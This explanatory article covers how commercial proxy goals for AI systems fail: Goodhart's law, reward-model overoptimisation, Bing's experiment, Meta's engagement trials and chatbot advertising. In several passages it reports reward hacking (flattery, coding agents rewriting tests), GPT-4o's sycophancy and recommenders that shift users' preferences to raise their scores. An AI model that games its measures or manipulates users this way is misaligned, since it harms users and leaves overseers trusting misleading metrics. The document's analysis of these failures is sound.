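# Profit, engagement, user satisfaction and energy saving as goals for AI systems, and how they go wrong

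## How an AI system gets an objective, and what a proxy measure is

Companies use AI systems to rank search results, recommend videos, set prices, answer customers and run the cooling in buildings. They mostly want ordinary things from these systems, such as more revenue, more use of the product, happier customers or a smaller energy bill. An objective is whatever developers train or instruct a system to increase or reduce. For a hotel's pricing software, it might be revenue per room.

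Developers can measure energy use with a meter, but they can't directly measure whether a customer is better off, so they measure something else in its place. This substitute is called a proxy measure, or proxy. For example, a streaming service that hopes its viewers enjoy the films may count the hours they watch. Welfare means how well people's lives go, which can differ from what they click, buy or rate highly. A gambler who is going broke may still open a betting app every day and give it five stars.

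A proxy measure may stop matching what the company wants, as when pushy selling raises this month's revenue but drives off loyal customers. It may also match the company's interests while customers end up worse off. Better measurement can reduce the first problem, but it cannot resolve a conflict between the company's interests and other people's.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which explain what counts as an AI system under the EU's AI Act, make a related distinction between a system's objectives and its intended purpose. A corporate assistant may have the objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately and with few failures. Its purpose is to help a department do its work, and whether it does so also depends on the documents, the instructions for use and the workflow around it. The guidelines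 add that some objectives are implicit, meaning that no developer wrote them down and an observer can only infer them from the system's behaviour or the assumptions behind it.

### Three routes to an objective

An AI system can get its objective during training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. For a chatbot, the score often comes from a reward model, which predicts the rating a person would give. A bank might build one from 50,000 customer ratings of support chats, then use it to score millions of practice conversations that no customer sees. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the standard method in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to predict which one they pick, combining everything they cared about, from truth to tone,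 into one number. Training then pushes the chatbot towards answers with high predicted scores, with a penalty for straying far from the model it started as.

A company can also state the objective in words. Many firms that use a language model don't train it but write a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation. One sentence in that prompt about raising sales can quickly change what the model aims for. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls such firms operators, and its constitution for Claude discusses how the model should weigh Anthropic, operators and end users against one another. The model therefore already has dispositions from its training when it receives the operator's instructions.

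Prompts often contain constraints too. A constraint is a limit the system may not cross, whatever it would gain. For example, a travel company's chatbot may sell as many upgrades as it can but must never misstate the refund rules. A weighted penalty is weaker, because a large enough gain can outweigh it. If the chatbot loses 20 points for a misleading claim but gains 50 for the resulting sale, it still gains 30 points overall. Only tests can show whether a model treats a written limit as a constraint or as one more consideration.

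The least visible way for a system to get an objective is through its owner's choice between versions. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a product to random groups of real users and compares the results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes how Microsoft tested six designs of a "Find a home" box on its MSN property site, which earned a referral fee when visitors clicked through to partner sites. The team judged the designs on average revenue per user, and the winner raised it by almost 10%. The box had no objective of its own, but a company that makes hundreds of choices this way will end up with a product that is good at earning revenue, whether or not its builders intended that.

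One case in the spring of 2025 involved all three routes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. Among other changes, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training score. It launched the update because people in a small A/B test seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt that something was off. OpenAI first responded by changing the system prompt, then withdrew the update completely.

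### Optimisation pressure and Goodhart's law

A poor proxy may do little damage when there is no optimisation pressure on it. Optimisation pressure is how hard and how widely a system searches for ways to raise its score. Software that tests ten thousand price combinations a night applies far more of it than a shopkeeper who tries three prices a year.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tested the effect of increasing optimization pressure on a reward model. The researchers used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on labels from the large model. In one version, a language model wrote *n* answers to a prompt and the researchers kept the one that the small model scored highest, so a larger *n* meant more pressure. As *n* grew, the large model's score for the chosen answers rose and then fell, while the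 small model's score kept rising. Because the experiment compared two models, human raters' scores could start to fall at a different point. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that a reward model trained on more comparisons can be optimized harder before the results get worse, but this limit grows only roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

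Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop measuring well once people make it a target. If a call centre pays staff by calls closed per hour, they will soon close many calls without solving the problem, and many customers will ring back. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the familiar wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

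*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height is only loosely correlated with ability, so the tallest recruits will on average be less able than one would predict from their height, though the team may still be better than one drawn at random. A worse problem arises when selection reaches values of the measure so extreme that its old link to the goal no longer holds, because the change can come suddenly and with little warning. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) similarly distinguishes a weak law, under which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it harms the goal. A diagnosis of Goodhart's law is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which of the two applies.

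### The Bing experiment

Kohavi and colleagues report that executives at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, had two leading long-term goals: query share, which is Bing's portion of the searches made on all search engines, and revenue per search. Then, because of a bug in an experiment, one group of users saw very poor results. In that group, distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, so the figures the company used to track its progress improved even though the search results were worse.

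The explanation is simple once one pictures the user. Someone who gets bad results has to search again, which adds queries. The advertisements on the page now look useful by comparison, so more people click them, which adds revenue. Kohavi and colleagues took the query count apart to show where the trouble sat:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

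A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose, with invented figures, that a typical user has 10 sessions a month and makes 2 queries in each, for a total of 20. The bug raises queries per session to 2.2 and the total to 22, a gain of 10%. If annoyed users later have 9 sessions a month instead of 10, the total falls to 19.8, slightly below the original 20. The damage could take longer to show up in revenue. With 30% more revenue per session, Bing would have to lose about 23% of its sessions before revenue fell below its original level.

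Of the three factors, the number of users can't help judge an experiment, because the experimenters decide how many people see each version. Queries per session should fall if people find answers faster, but a fall may also mean that they gave up, so the team wanted fewer queries only if users completed their task. The team made sessions per user a key component of its measure of success, reasoning that satisfied people come back. It still wanted Bing to raise revenue, but without reducing measures such as sessions per user.

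Kohavi and colleagues infer the long-run loss rather than measure it, by comparison with a shop that raises its prices, takes more money for a while and then loses customers to competitors. The inference is plausible for search, where users can easily switch to a rival, but weaker for products that are hard to leave. Sessions per user is still a proxy. It measures engagement, meaning recorded use of a product, and people return to products out of habit as well as satisfaction.

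Microsoft has kept working on the problem, which generative AI has made harder because a person who reads a good answer on the results page may not click anything. For *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) asked trained judges to review recordings of search sessions. In a sample that deliberately over-represented difficult sessions, 53.2% of the queries without a click had succeeded, and 6.5% of those with a click had failed. The team used such judgements to build a new success score, which they compared with sessions per user in 12 experiments. The two measures agreed in seven experiments and moved in opposite directions in one. In the other four, the new score showed no clear movement. Hwang and colleagues caution that agreement does not prove that either measure captures satisfaction. The judges inferred success from what people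 did, without asking them.

*Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) reports a live test of an AI search system on 1% of the traffic of Baidu, the Chinese search engine. Page views rose by 1.04%, time spent by 0.52% and daily active users by 1.85%, while the rate at which people changed their query fell by 1.45%. As the Bing case suggests, worse results could have produced the gains in page views and time spent. The fall in changed queries and the rise in daily users are better evidence that the new system helped.

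### Omission, gaming and influence

Bing's error was one of omission, because neither queries nor revenue measured whether people found what they were looking for. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a finer classification by Pan and colleagues, which separates errors of weighting, concept and scope. Bing's was partly an error of scope, since a short experiment cannot count the customers who will leave later.

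A proxy measure can leave out something people value without causing harm. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. If the score counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the robot can't raise its score by switching to a cleaning plan that is worse for the owner. If the score counts only the attic, a clean attic scores 1 and a clean bedroom and kitchen score 0, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. Omissions can cause harm when the omitted things together matter more to the owner than something the score includes.

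Gaming requires both a gap in the measure and a search that finds it. The technical term is reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way that does not serve the purpose behind it. For example, a support agent with a target for closed tickets closes them without solving anything. Wang and colleagues list wordy answers and flattery among the common forms in chatbots, and, in AI agents that write software, rewriting the tests that were supposed to check the code. The word "gaming" implies only that the search found such a method, not that anyone intended it. Bing's bug does not count because it was an accident, but it would count if an automated system with control over the results had found the same trick while searching for revenue. Some definitions are stricter. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses "reward hacking" only when the optimised system does worse on the true goal than the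 system it started from, so a merely useless trick would not count.

A system can also raise its score by changing the people whose behaviour the score measures. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a news recommender that developers judge on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can learn more about its readers, or it can make them more predictable by shifting their interests or driving away those who are hard to predict. In simple test problems, systems trained in the ordinary way did not use the second option. The researchers then ran several learners side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. The learners now often used the second option, although the performance measure had not changed. In a simulated news site, this selection made readers' interests drift earlier, faster and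 further. The researchers had built the possibility of drift into the simulation, so it is not evidence about any real news feed. The result is still relevant to A/B testing, because a company that keeps whichever version scores best is also running a selection loop.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a numerical example of the same problem. Bob, a hypothetical user, does not want to see conspiracy theories, so his first exposure counts as −100. But that exposure also makes him a believer, and he values each later one at +100. The total is zero after two exposures and +100 after three, so a system that maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment will convert him. Unlike a score produced by gaming, Bob's later ratings are sincere. A satisfaction survey would not reveal the problem, because he would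 answer it after his conversion. Bing's remedy would not help either, because he may well visit more often than before. Whether his earlier or his later preferences should count is a question about values, and Carroll and colleagues find no rule for choosing between them that avoids serious drawbacks.

Telling these failures apart in practice takes several kinds of evidence. Company documents and court records can show which numbers a firm pursues, but seldom what happened to its users. Mathematical models, training experiments and simulated businesses show how a failure works, but under assumptions that may not hold for real customers. Market data and incident reports cover real people, but in settings where many things change at once. Randomised trials isolate a cause, though often over a short period, and OpenAI's A/B test gave positive results for a model that the company withdrew within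 days.

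## Which goals companies set: evidence from their own documents and from court

Engagement is the best documented of the ordinary commercial goals. YouTube and Facebook publicly explained how they pursued it, and lawsuits later revealed some of Facebook's internal documents.

YouTube at first ranked videos largely by how many people clicked on them. A click counted even if the viewer left after five seconds, so a misleading thumbnail could raise a video's ranking. In 2012 the company began to favour watch time, the minutes people spend watching. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice-president of engineering, wrote in a 2021 company post that views immediately dropped by 20%, and that YouTube accepted the loss because it thought viewers got more value. Watch time was probably a better proxy for that value than clicks. It was also a growth target, since YouTube aimed to reach a billion hours of viewing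 a day by the end of 2016.

Watch time doesn't measure whether viewers later regret what they watched. Goodrow's post describes a partial remedy: YouTube asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued" watch time. Few people answer the surveys, so the company trained a model to predict everyone else's ratings. This gives YouTube a satisfaction objective that is much like a chatbot's reward model and can be gamed in the same way.

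In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that product teams would now aim for "meaningful social interactions" instead of helping people find relevant content, and that time spent on the site would probably fall. Weeks later he told investors that showing fewer viral videos had already cut it by about 50 million hours a day. Documents that the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 show how Facebook scored these interactions. A like earned one point, a reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment 30. An angry argument with ten substantial comments therefore earned as much as 300 likes, before adjustments for how well the people knew each other. Facebook did give up some viewing time, but it replaced one engagement measure with another.

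### The Los Angeles trial

In early 2026 a Los Angeles jury heard the first of thousands of lawsuits that accuse social media companies of designing their products to be addictive. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley, said she became addicted as a child and that this worsened her mental health. Section 230 of a 1996 US law shields platforms from liability for what their users post. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), her lawyers therefore built the case on design features such as autoplay and infinite scroll (a feed that never ends). TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled before the trial, leaving Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google's YouTube as defendants.

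Kaley's lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, used Meta's internal documents to argue that the company had aimed to increase the time people spent on its apps. He showed jurors a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg set a goal of raising time spent by 12% in 2016, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). WBHM's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* describes documents about children below Instagram's minimum age of 13, including a 2015 estimate that 30% of American 10- to 12-year-olds used Instagram and a goal of increasing the time 10-year-olds spent there. According to a 2020 document, 11-year-olds were four times as likely as older users to keep coming back to Facebook. Zuckerberg said he did not remember the context of an email from more than ten years ago.

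Zuckerberg's main reply was that Meta once had goals for time but that he had decided, "at some point", to stop giving them to teams. California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* reports that most of the documents about time spent dated from 2017 or 2018, which partly supports him. Two documents from 2022 are harder to reconcile with his account. One listed "milestones" for Instagram, in which average daily use rose from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. The other was a performance review in which Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, described his primary goal as keeping the app culturally relevant, "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens". The review is stronger evidence because it ties Mosseri's main goal to time, whereas the milestones may only be forecasts.

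According to the broadcaster KQ2, Zuckerberg also testified that time spent was a proxy for how Instagram was doing against competitors such as TikTok. He denied trying to maximise it and said his basic assumption was that people do more of something if it is valuable. That may well be true, but a company that treats time as a sign of value assumes the converse, that people who do more of something get more value from it. That assumption failed at Bing, where users searched more because their results were bad.

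On 25 March 2026 the jury found both companies negligent and their negligence a substantial factor in harming Kaley. It awarded $6 million in damages, half of it punitive, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. Meta responded that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex" and that no one can link it to a single app. During the trial, the defendants had repeatedly objected that questions were straying into content, for which the law protects them. In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed its notice of appeal in July, and Google said YouTube would appeal too.

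The internal papers are good evidence of what Meta aimed at and what it knew about its young users, but much weaker evidence of how much harm the goal did. A plan to raise time spent by 12% doesn't establish that time rose, that the plan caused the rise, or that teenagers would have been happier without it. Lanier also had a strong incentive to pick the most damaging papers. The verdict addresses harm to one person, under the civil standard of what is more likely than not, and gives no estimate for the average teenager. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) attacks the verdicts but still accuses Meta of putting growth metrics ahead of user safety, which shows that one can accept the evidence about the goal and reject the legal conclusion.

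### Settlements and the New Mexico verdict

No second Los Angeles jury has tested the claim. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that the next two teenagers whose cases the court had selected either settled or dropped their claims. Meta settled with two more in October. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap settled with the same two on 2 November, ending the second trial during jury selection. These settlements are weak evidence about harm, since a company may pay to avoid the cost and risk of a trial even when it expects to win.

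One day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found against Meta, with a penalty of $375 million. The state had sued under its consumer protection law, alleging that Meta had misled the public about how safe its platforms were for children and had exposed children to sexual predators. Fortune (2026) reports that prosecutors questioned Mosseri about profits and product features, but also about policies that might contribute to unwanted contact with adults. This verdict is less direct evidence about engagement as a goal, because a platform can fail to keep predators out whatever its recommender maximises. Meta said it would appeal this verdict too. In October a New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion in a separate case about the privacy of Facebook data (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*).

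The states' lawsuits have changed Meta's products more than Kaley's case has. In August 2026 Meta settled with nearly all of those states for about $18 billion, to be paid over ten years. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists the new rules for users under 18. They include a daily limit of two hours across Facebook and Instagram, which teenagers can lift only with a parent's permission, a default block between midnight and 6am, and a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use. Direct messages are exempt from the time limit and the block.

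These rules limit engagement without changing what the recommender is designed to increase during the two hours. Teenagers can switch to a feed without personalised recommendations and turn off autoplay, but neither is the default. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified for the states, made this objection in ABC News' *Meta's new rules for kids go further, but critics say not enough* (2026), comparing the limit to two hours of cigarettes a day. The comparison assumes that the content itself is harmful. If the main harm is lost sleep, a night-time block could help a good deal even with the same recommender.

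### Why companies choose engagement

Engagement is easy to measure because a platform's servers already record every click and every minute of use. A team that changes how videos start can see the effect on viewing within days, whereas an effect on users' sleep or friendships might take months to show and would require surveys. On platforms funded by advertising, more scrolling also brings in more revenue because it leaves room for more ads.

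Competition also gives companies a reason to pursue engagement. Zuckerberg told the court that time spent is one of the few measures companies can use to compare themselves with rivals. Meta also argues that teenagers who hit a limit on one app move to another. It must pay about $5.3 billion of its settlement only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks, and pay matching sums. Meta has an obvious interest in binding its competitors, but any company that competes for the same hours has reason to fear being the only one to cut back. This could keep engagement goals in place even where executives doubt them.

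### What chatbot companies say they optimise for

Chatbot companies could learn from the example of social media, and some have publicly rejected engagement as a goal. Anthropic's constitution says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. In February 2026 the company said that Claude would carry no advertising, partly because ads would give the company a reason to optimise for time spent and return visits. Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business customers, so it gives up less revenue by refusing ads than a company with a large free service would.

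In August 2025, a few months after withdrawing the overly agreeable GPT-4o update, OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. The company wrote that it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, and promised to measure long-term usefulness as well as whether users liked an answer when they read it.

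But in the same post, OpenAI says it watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which is a measure of engagement, like Bing's sessions per user. Some of those who return may have come to depend on the chatbot for company. OpenAI expects helpful answers to lead to long subscriptions, and subscriptions give it some reason not to prolong conversations, because a subscriber pays the same for ten messages as for a thousand, while every message adds to the company's computing costs.

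Advertising weakens that reason. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once called ads a "last resort", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test them on the free service and on Go, its $8-a-month subscription. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) contains the company's clearest promise about engagement: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." OpenAI also promised that ads would not influence answers, that it would label them clearly, and that it would put user trust and experience before revenue.

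How advertisers pay affects which conversations earn OpenAI the most. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* that the price of a thousand ad views fell from $60 to $25 within weeks. At the lower price, OpenAI has to show 2.4 times as many ads to earn the same amount, and longer conversations would be one way to fit them in. Payment per click or per sale makes revenue depend less on time, because a short conversation that ends in a purchase can earn more than a long one about philosophy. But it also gives OpenAI a reason to steer people towards buying things.

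By 31 August 2026, when OpenAI published *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), advertisers in most campaigns paid per click or aimed for a result such as a sale. Ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, and ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. That is less than a dollar per user per year, compared with $96 a year for a Go subscription, so advertising gives OpenAI only a modest reason to change how ChatGPT behaves. Stan asks whether annual ad revenue could reach $100 billion by 2030, which would make that reason far stronger.

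The August post repeats the promises about labelling, privacy and the independence of answers, but omits the January 2026 promise about time spent. The omission doesn't amount to a withdrawal, because OpenAI also wrote that its ad principles still guide the platform. It reported that its measures of trust and user experience had "remained strong", without giving figures. Its ad business has grown quickly since January. In October it added a visual ad format and more tools for measuring what ads achieve (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026).

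Whether the promise holds depends partly on how well OpenAI separates its systems. According to OpenAI's help page for advertisers, one system selects ads by their expected relevance and outcomes, using the current conversation and, if the user allows it, other ChatGPT activity. Even if this system is completely separate from the model that writes the answers, advertising could still shape the answers through A/B tests, if the company preferred versions of ChatGPT that brought in more ad revenue. Putting trust before revenue would rule this out, but outsiders can't check that without seeing how OpenAI chooses between versions. NYU Stern's critique, *OpenAI's New Business Model*, calls for regular independent audits and a strict separation between the teams that optimise ads and those that align the model.

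Companies are more open about pursuing user satisfaction. OpenAI has described training on thumbs-up clicks, and other companies use public votes to promote their models. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a high score on LMArena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta explained in a note that the score belonged to an experimental version tuned for "conversationality", which was not the version developers could download. Meta had evidently tuned a model to win visitors' votes.

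### Profit and energy as direct instructions

Companies usually give AI systems profit as a goal indirectly, through ad clicks or subscriptions, but they can also ask for it directly. In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Its system prompt included an instruction to generate profits by stocking popular products and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. This was an experiment, and few businesses publish the prompts they give their agents, so published documents don't show how common such instructions are. They are easy to write, and the owner can check the result on a bank statement.

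Energy goals come with better paperwork, because building owners often write them into contracts. Under an energy performance contract, a contractor installs equipment or software and the owner pays for it out of the savings. A meter can record how much energy a building used, but no meter can record what it would have used otherwise, so the two sides have to agree on an estimate:

savings = estimated use without the changes − measured use

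If a building is estimated to use 1,000 megawatt-hours without the contractor's work and it uses 850, the contractor gets credit for saving 150. If the estimate was 50 too high, a third of that saving never happened. The contractor has a financial reason to argue for a high estimate.

Data centres commonly use a ratio called power usage effectiveness, which is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. In 2016, Google's AI company DeepMind said it had trained neural networks to predict this ratio as part of its work on data-centre cooling. It trained others to predict temperature and pressure, so that it could check each recommended action against the site's operating limits. Those limits are constraints in the sense used here, and DeepMind included them from the start.

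The ratio is an odd target because it can improve when a site wastes energy. A site whose computers use 10 units of energy and whose cooling uses 2 has a ratio of 1.2. If the computers waste energy and use 12 units while cooling stays at 2, the ratio improves to about 1.17, although total use has risen from 12 units to 14. A system that controls only the cooling can't exploit this, but one that also schedules the computers' work could.

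## Mathematical models of what happens when a proxy is maximised

A data centre can improve its efficiency ratio while using more electricity. How much damage that does depends on how hard the operator optimises the ratio and what else the operator can change to improve it. Mathematical models let researchers vary these conditions one at a time. The researcher defines both the proxy and the welfare it stands for, then tracks the two as optimisation pressure rises, which no company can do with its real customers. Because the researcher has invented both, the model may not match a real case.

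### A proxy that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, imagine a person who gives a robot a goal. The person's welfare rises with each of several attributes of the world, but the goal is a proxy that counts only some of them. Resources are limited, so past a certain point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another, and each attribute has a minimum value. The robot raises the proxy step by step for as long as it can.

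If this process settles, every uncounted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the robot could lower it slightly without losing any points and use the freed resources on something that counts. Its score would then rise, so the process would not have settled.

An invented example shows what this does to welfare. A video service has 100 units of effort to divide between making its videos gripping (a) and making them accurate (b), and accuracy can't fall below 0.1:

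welfare = ln a + ln b, with a + b ≤ 100 and b ≥ 0.1

The logarithms mean that doubling either quantity always adds the same amount of welfare, so losing a unit of accuracy reduces welfare more when accuracy is scarce. The proxy measures only a. The service starts with 10 units of each and leaves the other 80 unused.

| Stage | a (the proxy) | b | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 4.61 |
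| No idle effort left | 90 | 10 | 6.80 |
| Welfare back near its starting level | 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 99.9 | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| Best possible division | 50 | 50 | 7.82 |

Up to a = 90 the system draws on idle effort, and viewers gain. After that, every unit of grip comes out of accuracy. The last 9.9 units add 11% to the proxy and remove 4.50 of welfare, about twice what the first 80 units had added. A manager who watched only a would see steady progress throughout. (The route is an assumption, since the proof fixes where the system ends up but not how it gets there. A clumsier system might cut accuracy from the first day.)

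The loss depends on the shape of the welfare function and on how low accuracy can fall. If viewers valued the plain sum a + b, welfare would climb from 20 to 100, with no loss. If accuracy couldn't fall below 5, the system would stop at (95, 5) with a welfare of 6.16, which is worse than the peak but better than the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem contains general versions of both conditions. It requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable, and that at least one attribute missing from the proxy has a low enough minimum value for a given level of welfare. Under those conditions, maximising any fixed proxy that omits something will eventually push welfare below that level, whichever algorithm is used.

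They also apply the model to a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The feed starts out chronological or random, with plenty of diversity and well-being, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. Total value rises for a while, levels off and then falls, and the same happens whichever two attributes the proxy counts. For example, when all four attributes are at 5, the total is 20. If two of them drop to zero, the other two can reach about 7.07 each, for a total of only 14.1.

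None of these numbers comes from a real platform, but the example is relevant to the common response to criticism of adding a better measure of engagement to the score. Engagement quality in this model resembles the "meaningful social interactions" that Facebook adopted in 2018, and adding it doesn't protect whatever the score still omits.

### When does the theorem bite?

The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the theorem's main condition is too weak, because it doesn't guarantee that people end up worse off than they began, as the floor of 5 shows. Neth also considers the condition too strong, because it excludes any welfare function with a lowest possible value, and a proxy can still do harm when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

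He offers a simpler test, called Actual Balance. Some attribute that the proxy omits must be above its floor today, and every possible world with that attribute at its floor must be worse than today's. If both conditions hold, maximising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than at the start. The video service fails the test with a floor of 5 but meets it with a floor of 0.1, because the best it can then do with accuracy at the floor is 2.30, compared with 4.61 now.

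This version is more useful outside mathematics because a company can ask it in plain terms: if something we don't measure fell as low as it could go, could any amount of what we do measure make up for it? The answer is clearly no for the safety of a medicine, but it may well be yes for the variety of sandwiches in a staff canteen. Neth stresses that the result holds only in the long run and doesn't show how soon the problems begin.

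Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to forbid the robot from changing anything the proxy omits. In the video example, the service then stops with grip at 90 and accuracy still at 10, where welfare is highest for that route. The other is to keep changing the proxy. At that same point, an extra unit of accuracy is worth about nine times as much to viewers as an extra unit of grip, so the owner should switch to counting accuracy, and stop when both are at 50. Changing the proxy works only if the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for people to react.

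Neth replies that both remedies depend on measurements companies can't make, which is why they use proxies. Someone would have to measure an attribute to hold it constant, or to know that it now matters nine times as much. He is more sympathetic to a modest rule of maximising the proxy, watching how things are going overall, and stopping when they get worse. Even then, someone has to notice the harm, which may arrive late or have some other cause. At Bing, the executives' two main metrics both improved while the search results got worse.

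### Proxies that leave nothing out

Neth also objects that the model covers only proxies that omit attributes. A proxy might instead include every attribute but weigh them wrongly, or measure something different that tends to move with the goal. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but trade them off at the wrong rates.

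Their example is an AI agent that buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant. Its proxy rewards both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate figures for each. Cheaper ingredients allow more meals but reduce satisfaction. Cross and colleagues prove that for every outcome in which neither figure can rise unless the other falls, however bad that outcome is, some proxy of this kind ranks it highest. One such outcome is a restaurant that serves as many meals as possible and satisfies nobody.

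In the video service example, even a small error in the proxy's weights can lead to a bad outcome. The proxy 1.01a + b counts grip and accuracy almost equally. When all 100 units are in use, it equals 100 + 0.01a, so the system still maximises a, and welfare still ends at 2.30, as if the proxy had left accuracy out. The proxy 2 ln a + ln b overweights grip far more, yet the system settles at about (66.7, 33.3), where welfare is 7.71, close to the best possible 7.82. This proxy does well because it has diminishing returns, as the viewers' welfare does, so each further cut in accuracy lowers the proxy by more as accuracy becomes scarce.

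Companies often combine measures with fixed weights, as Facebook did when it gave one point for a like and 30 for a substantial comment. Trade-offs on a real site won't follow a straight line, so the result may be less extreme than in the model. Still, designers of such scores should probably worry less about whether a comment earns 30 points or 25 than about whether the hundredth comment should earn as many as the first.

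Cross and colleagues also ask how well a developer can screen out bad proxies by testing. In their railway example, two trains approach a junction and an AI agent controls two switches. People value the outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1: 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, depending on which, and 0 if both turn and collide. The agent agrees with people about three of the four outcomes but values the collision at 1, so it will crash the trains if it optimises hard enough.

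In general, if people regard no outcome as perfect, one wrong value can make a proxy catastrophic, so only a test that demands complete agreement excludes every catastrophic proxy. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 possible settings, and an agent could agree with people on 99.9999% of them and still prefer a crash. The test can be less strict if people consider many outcomes perfect, because a catastrophic agent would have to be wrong about all of those too.

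These theorems prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but they don't show how often training would produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this. One of their proxies matches human values everywhere except for a thin spike over the worst outcome, and they describe it as not particularly natural. Developers also choose test cases deliberately. Anyone testing railway software would try the collision first, and would probably add a constraint forbidding it whatever the agent's values were. The argument has more force when nobody can list the catastrophic outcomes in advance, which is closer to the position of a company that sells a chatbot to millions of people.

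### Searching for the most profitable strategy

A system can also do harm in a single step, by picking the top entry from a very long list. In *An Unethical Optimization Principle*, Beale, Battey and colleagues (2019) consider an AI that sets insurance prices. It estimates the risk-adjusted return of each available strategy and chooses the one with the highest estimate. A few of the strategies are unethical, for instance because they exploit customers' psychology or their reluctance to shop around.

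Beale and colleagues define "unethical" in economic terms: people who found out about the strategy might punish the company with fines, claims for compensation or a boycott. The AI's estimates leave out that cost. Unethical strategies therefore look more profitable than they are, and the AI is more likely to choose one than their share of the list would suggest. The increase is an odds ratio:

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [η / (1 − η)]

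Here η is the share of all strategies that are unethical, and p is the chance that the AI picks an unethical one. A ratio of 1 means the AI is no more likely to pick an unethical strategy than a random draw would be.

The ratio depends on the distribution of returns. A distribution has thin tails if extreme values are very rare, as with people's heights, and fat tails if they occur now and then, as with fortunes. With thin tails, the best strategies on a long list earn nearly the same, so a small unfair advantage decides which comes first. If returns follow a bell curve and unethical strategies have a higher average return or a wider spread, even slightly, the ratio grows without limit as the list gets longer, and the AI becomes almost certain to choose an unethical strategy even if only one in a thousand is unethical.

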